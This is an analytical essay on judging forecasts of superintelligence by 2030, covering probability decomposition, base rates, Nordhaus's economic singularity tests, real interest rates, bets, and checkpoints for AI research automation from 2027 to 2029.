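The misses on AI tests are the best evidence of excess caution. Lifland wrote in 2022 that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated progress" on MATH and MMLU. Caution is usually a sound habit, though. In the tournament, it would have improved forecasts about climate technology, and simply predicting no change was hard to beat. Forecasters also sometimes expect too much of AI, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses such cases. In one survey that the AI Futures Project cites, respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of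 2025, and the best model reached 81%. But they expected only about half the revenue that AI companies earned.

People at AI companies could predict early dates because of who chooses to work there, even if they have no special knowledge. Suppose 10% of computer scientists expect superintelligence within five years, and they are nine times as likely as the others to take jobs in advanced AI. Half of the people who take those jobs will then expect it when they start. Beliefs also spread among colleagues. In 2021 Lifland discounted the views of people in AI for this reason. In 2024 he moved his own median from 2038 to 2035, and he thinks this was at least partly because he had spent time with people who expected AGI sooner.

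The tournament's results fit this explanation too, since climate experts were even more hopeful about climate technology than superforecasters were. But the optimists' forecasts on AI were closer, so selection for optimism does not make a forecast wrong. Selection also cannot be the whole explanation, because computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave almost the same forecasts in the panel's first waves. If working on AI were enough to produce early dates, the industry staff should have given earlier dates than the others. The people who expect a runaway by 2030 seem to be a narrower group of company leaders, some of their researchers and specialists in AI forecasting.

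Neither explanation accounts well for the gap of about twenty years between the panel's dates for eight-hour software tasks and for AGI. Forecasters who expected AI to do these tasks by 2028 or 2030 believed in rapid progress, but they thought AI could do very well on such tasks and still be a long way from outperforming professionals in every desk job. Epoch AI similarly notes that people can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still expect AGI late, because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. It sees this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, an AI company whose founders expect AGI later.

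For AGI to arrive in 2030, AI would have to reach it in about a sixth of the time that the experts' median forecast implies. AI has beaten their forecasts by an even larger factor on a single programming test, but the experts have no track record yet in forecasting when AI will be able to do whole occupations.

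## How to judge a date such as 2030 before it arrives

Anyone who expects superintelligence by 2030 must also accept some claims that people can check sooner. They should be able to say what would count as failure and how likely each step toward superintelligence is. If investors agreed with them, long-term interest rates would probably be higher. AI research would also have to change in particular ways during 2027 and 2028 for the prediction to come true.

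### Saying what would count as failure

"By 2030" can mean before 2030 begins or before it ends. As of December 2026, that leaves either three years or four. "Superintelligence" is even vaguer. The economist William Nordhaus quotes a definition by Bostrom that requires AI to be "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. There is no accepted test of general wisdom, so if an AI produced a famous proof, one person could say the forecast had come true while another denied it for decades.

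A more precise version could count the claim as true only if one AI system meets all these conditions by December 31, 2030:

- **Fields.** Before 2028, an independent panel draws 50 fields at random from a list that covers all intellectual work. The AI outperforms the best human experts in at least 48 of them.
- **Tasks.** The tests include projects that take experts months and work that no computer can grade. Human judges compare the results without knowing who produced them.
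- **Independence.** The AI gets the same instructions as the experts and no further help.
- **Evidence.** The panel confirms the result by the end of June 2031. If it cannot, the claim counts as false.

The numbers are arbitrary, but fixing them in advance stops people from choosing them to suit the outcome. Allowing two failures accounts for fields where extra intelligence hardly helps. The deadline for evidence accounts for the possibility that a company has such a system and keeps it secret.

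An intelligence explosion needs its own criterion, and Chan and colleagues say that how to define one precisely is still an open problem. One option is to require that six months bring as much progress as three years did at the earlier pace. If algorithmic efficiency had been doubling every 4.5 months, it would have to double eight times in six months.

Some forecasts assume that governments will not slow AI down. This condition is fair if the forecaster says which laws or agreements would count as a slowdown. Otherwise, the forecaster can blame any new regulation if the forecast fails. A statement that superintelligence "could" arrive by 2030 cannot be proved wrong, even if it has not arrived by then.

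### Multiplying the steps

Breaking a forecast into steps shows where its probability comes from. The numbers in this example are only illustrative:

- There is a 70% chance that companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2028.
- If they do, there is a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion follows.
- If it does, there is a 40% chance that it produces superintelligence by the end of 2030.

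The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14, or 14%. The table shows how the result changes when one or all of these numbers move by 20 percentage points.

| Number changed | 20 points lower | 20 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Automation (70%) | 10% | 18% |
| Explosion (50%) | 8% | 20% |
| Superintelligence in time (40%) | 7% | 21% |
| All three | 3% | 38% |

People who disagree only moderately about each step can therefore differ more than tenfold about the result.

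Each probability has to be the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. In the example, the overall chance of an explosion through this route is 35%, because automation may not happen. Someone who multiplies by 35% instead of 50% counts the doubt about automation twice and gets 10%.

The steps in a forecast can also share causes. Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could prevent an explosion: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow processes such as training runs. If AI has an 80% chance of overcoming each one, and the four are independent, it has a 41% chance of overcoming them all. But better research judgment might help with several of them at once. If AI would overcome either all four or none, the chance would be 80%.

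The 14% also leaves out other routes to superintelligence. Companies might automate research without an explosion and still reach superintelligence in time, or reach it while people still do part of the research. If the first route has a 10% chance of success when there is no explosion, and the second has a 5% chance when full automation comes late or never, the two routes add 3.5 and 1.5 points, which raises the total to 19%. Splitting one route into many steps makes the other routes easy to overlook. It can also produce a low total even when every step looks likely, since ten steps with an 80% chance each give only 11%.

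### Base rates for something that has never happened

A base rate is how often similar things have happened before. Superintelligence has never happened, but that does not make its probability zero. A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a starting point. After n trials without a success, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

m ÷ (n + m + 1).

AI became a named field in 1956, and 70 full years have passed since then without success. If each year counts as a trial, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 4/75 chance, or about 5%, of success in the four years from 2027 to 2030. If the count starts after 2012, when neural networks began to dominate the field, there are only 14 years without success, and the same rule gives 21%.

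The choice of trial matters even more. Suppose each trial is a fixed amount of computing, and the total ever used for AI grows 2.5-fold a year. By the end of 2030 the total will be 39 times as large, and the rule gives a 97% chance. Another approach is to count economic transformations. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) defines transformative AI as technology that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Two such revolutions in about 12,000 years imply a chance of roughly 1 in 1,500 for any four-year period. But growth has sped up over the very long run, as Ord notes from Kremer's work, so this average is probably too low for the present.

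A base rate is therefore only a starting point, which the forecaster must adjust for evidence. A 5% chance means odds of 1 to 19. Suppose someone thinks that METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic is four times as likely if superintelligence is coming by 2030 as if it is not. The odds become 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. Someone who already chose the 21% starting point because of recent progress should not count that progress again.

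### Nordhaus's economic tests

Nordhaus wanted a "running scoreboard" of whether the economy is approaching a singularity, which he treats as a sharp and continuing acceleration of growth. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), he points out that people cannot eat electronic output, so cheap computing transforms the whole economy only if it can replace other things that production needs, especially labor. The elasticity of substitution between computing and these inputs has to be above 1. If it is below 1, further progress in computing eventually stops mattering to the economy.

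In one of his simulations, the elasticity is 1.25 and capital becomes 10% more productive every year. Computers and software take over a growing share of production, and growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, points out that growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. The simulation therefore leaves out recursive self-improvement, which could make the change much faster.

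Nordhaus derived six tests from this theory. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates three of them every month.

| What should happen before a singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labor easily | Unclear, with an elasticity near 1 | Omitted because it is hard to measure |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative | Neutral |
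| Capital earns a rising share of income | Positive, but about a century away | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Negative | Omitted because the ratio could also fall |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Positive, but over a century away | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
| Official figures miss more and more productivity growth | Negative | Omitted until better data exist |

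Nordhaus got his distant dates by extending the trends until growth took off in his model. In 2021 he still concluded that the singularity was not near.

The Stanford researchers added indicators such as interest rates and electricity generation, for a total of 12. In July 2026 they rated two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and found "no decisive evidence" overall. They compare recent data with simulations based on data up to 2019. A value above 80% of the simulated ones counts as mild evidence, and one above 95% as strong. The six mild or strong ratings exceed the two or three expected by chance, but the simulations hold each trend flat after 2010, so an old trend that continues counts as evidence. Both strong ratings, for capital's share of income and for the share of software and research in business assets, come from trends that began long before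 today's AI.

Productivity data are harder to interpret than the neutral rating suggests. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as companies started to benefit from AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares recent growth with 2009 instead of the computer boom of the late 1990s. During that boom, output grew about 5% a year, well above its norm of 3%, which resembles what Nordhaus was looking for. The rise in productivity after the 2009 crisis does not, because it happened when employers cut labor faster than output fell.

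These tests can detect a transformation only after it has reached the economy. If companies automated AI research in 2028 and an explosion followed within a year, the official figures might show little of it until 2030 or later. The results are good evidence that no economic singularity is under way in 2026, but they provide almost no evidence about whether superintelligence will arrive by 2030.

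### Why interest rates should rise

Investors look ahead, so their behavior could reveal whether they expect a transformation. Chow and colleagues argue that the best indicator is the real interest rate, the rate after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. If many people expect this, lenders can charge more. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, so either expectation should raise rates.

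In the simplest version,

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction.

Impatience is how much people prefer having things now. The factor θ (theta) measures how quickly extra money loses value to them as they get richer. *AGI and the EMH*, the blog post behind the paper, calculates that if everyone were certain growth would rise from 2% to 30%, real rates would rise from 3% to 31%. Those figures fit an impatience of 1% and a θ of 1. EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.

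In historical data, higher expected growth has gone with higher long-term real interest rates. Chow and colleagues found this by comparing yields on inflation-linked bonds in four countries with later growth, and by using surveys of inflation expectations from 89 countries. But such bonds have existed for only a few decades, and nobody has seen how they respond to expectations of 30% growth.

Investors are also unlikely to be certain. The table applies the simple formula to a ten-year bond bought at the end of 2026. It assumes that growth stays at 2% until 2031 and that investors then see some chance of a jump to 30%.

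| Chance of explosive growth from 2031 | Ten-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 14% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 8.2% |
| 100% | 19.8% |

The actual 10-year real rate was 2.91% on December 2, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). That is almost exactly what the formula gives for ordinary growth, but the formula can be off by more than a percentage point. At the end of 2022, the 30-year real rate was 1.6%, while the formula predicts 3% for growth of 2%. Current rates are therefore strong evidence that most investors do not expect explosive growth in the early 2030s, but they cannot show whether investors put the chance at 1% or 14%.

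The 30-year Treasury yield, before subtracting inflation, was 0.62 percentage points higher on November 23 than a year earlier, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). Stanford raised its rating of real interest rates from neutral in June to mild evidence in July. The rise has other explanations, though. Storm (2026), in *Russell's Teapot*, attributes higher interest rates to tariffs, the Iran war and energy costs. Companies that borrow heavily to build data centers also push rates up, whether or not their investments pay off.

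### Evidence that rates might fall instead

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found that long-term US bond yields fell around the release of new AI models. It covered 30 release dates from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Average yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields fell mostly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected AGI sooner.

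In the simplest model, investors would have responded to each release by cutting their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 points, or by becoming less worried about an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi also consider that AI might shift wealth to people who save more, or make government bonds safer by improving the government's finances. They cannot tell which explanation is right, but they conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously.

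*AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The owners of risky assets collect much of the gain. Other people may expect to become poorer, so they save more and buy safe bonds. Uncertainty about the future can have the same effect. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025) raises a more basic objection, that "economic growth" is not a single thing. For example, people might save more if they expected AI to bring treatments that they could buy only later.

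These objections make low interest rates weaker evidence for a late date. If the gains from AI go mainly to a few, rates can be low even if people expect fast growth. Maresca's 11% is still well below the 30% in Chow and colleagues' argument.

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and fear of extinction also lowers prices. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote except for its preface, adds that investors may buy AI shares as insurance against a singularity that takes away their other income. The shares could then be expensive because investors fear such an event, even if they think it unlikely.

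Company spending points to higher growth than bonds do. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter calculate that the largest US technology companies' investment plans would be justified by a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. According to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, average economic growth in the Wachters' model rises from 2% to 7%. Even 7% is far from explosive growth, and the companies may be wrong or may be spending mainly to keep up with one another.

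### Bets

If low interest rates mean that investors expect no transformation, then, as Chow and colleagues point out, either investors are right or the market is badly mispriced. Anyone who thinks it is mispriced can bet against bonds. When the yield on a ten-year bond that pays everything at the end rises by one percentage point, its price falls by about 10%, and someone who has bet against it gains about that much. The bet pays off as soon as other investors change their minds, which could be years before superintelligence. But a war or a government deficit can also raise rates, so winning the bet proves little about AI.

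Someone who expects superintelligence by the end of 2030 has little reason to accept an ordinary bet on it, because they expect money to be nearly worthless, or everyone to be dead, by the time they win. A skeptic can solve this by paying first. For example, the skeptic gives the believer $100 now, and the believer pays back $200 at the end of 2030 if superintelligence does not exist. At 5% interest, the skeptic's $100 would otherwise grow to about $122, so the deal is worthwhile for the skeptic if the chance of superintelligence is below 39%, and for the believer if it is higher. Both have to agree on how to decide whether superintelligence exists, and the skeptic has to trust the believer to be able to pay the $200.

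A refusal to bet is weak evidence that someone is insincere, since they may dislike risk or need their savings. The terms they would accept are more informative, because they turn a vague belief into a probability.

### Honest updating and slipping dates

A forecaster can move a date later without being dishonest. If superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year, the median date is always between six and seven years away. Forecasts can also move earlier. Between 2020 and 2022, Cotra changed her median date for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040.

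A forecaster who expects to postpone a predicted date next year already has a reason to postpone it now, so the direction of an honest forecaster's revisions should be hard to predict. In 2025 Kokotajlo's median date moved later, and in 2026 it moved earlier, so he does not seem to be only postponing it. A forecaster who postpones the date by a year every year, yet stays just as confident in the same theory, is not learning from the failed predictions.

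Predictions of superintelligence by 2030 should include a probability. Suppose the chance of superintelligence by the end of 2030 was 50% under one theory and 5% under another. If it does not arrive, someone who had thought the theories equally good should now think there is a 66% chance that the second is the better one. A common scoring method squares the gap between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If superintelligence does not arrive, a 70% forecast scores 0.49 and a 14% forecast scores 0.02. If it does arrive, they score 0.09 and 0.74.

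Readers can check whether a forecaster leaves old predictions online, keeps the same definition of the singularity, and says beforehand which results would change the predicted date. An explanation given only after a prediction has failed deserves less trust.

### Checkpoints for 2027 to 2029

Chan and colleagues propose detecting the start of an explosion by tracking how much AI research AI does and how quickly AI improves. The first could be measured by the share of research contributions that come from AI, and the second by the efficiency of algorithms. They also want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, which would allow better estimates of r. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, so most of these data stay inside the company unless a law or an outside auditor requires disclosure.

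The table gives dates for checking these signs, assuming that a runaway by 2030 starts with full automation at the end of 2027. The position in the last column is about society more than AI research, so on some rows it is consistent with either result.

| Checkpoint | Runaway by 2030 | Self-improvement without a runaway | Fast AI, slow social change |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027: share of Anthropic's research and development that AI leads (26% in August 2026) | Nearly all | Higher, but people still choose the directions | Either |
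| Mid-2028: AI research projects that take people months | AI completes them, and progress accelerates | AI may complete them, but progress does not keep accelerating | AI may complete them, but few other businesses have reorganized |
| End of 2028: time for algorithms to double in efficiency, compared with a year earlier | About a third as long | As long or longer | Either |
| End of 2028: time for one full round of improvement | Falling well below three months | Still months, or shorter with smaller gains | Either |
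| End of 2029: effects outside AI companies | Rapid progress in many sciences, and intellectual work losing value | Large gains mainly where computers can check the answers | Many discoveries, but jobs and productivity near their old trends |

The figure of a third comes from Chan and colleagues' model, in which algorithms double in efficiency about four times in the first year after full automation. The last row follows a list in Korinek's slides for the Bank of England. He expects rapid progress in other sciences first, then a fall in the relative value of intellectual work, then robots that build more robots, and only then rapid economic growth. Ordinary GDP figures in 2029 would therefore not rule out runaway AI progress.

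The doubling time at the end of 2028 is the most useful checkpoint for a 2030 date. In the same model, progress becomes ten times as fast about a year and a half after full automation. If acceleration had not begun by January 2029, progress would reach that pace in mid-2030 at the earliest, leaving about six months to reach superintelligence before the end of 2030.

Forecasters can write down now how much this result would change their minds. Suppose someone gives superintelligence by 2030 a 14% chance, and thinks a sharply falling doubling time is 80% likely to appear if superintelligence is coming by then and 20% likely if it is not. Seeing the sharp fall would raise their forecast to 39%, and not seeing it would lower the forecast to 4%.
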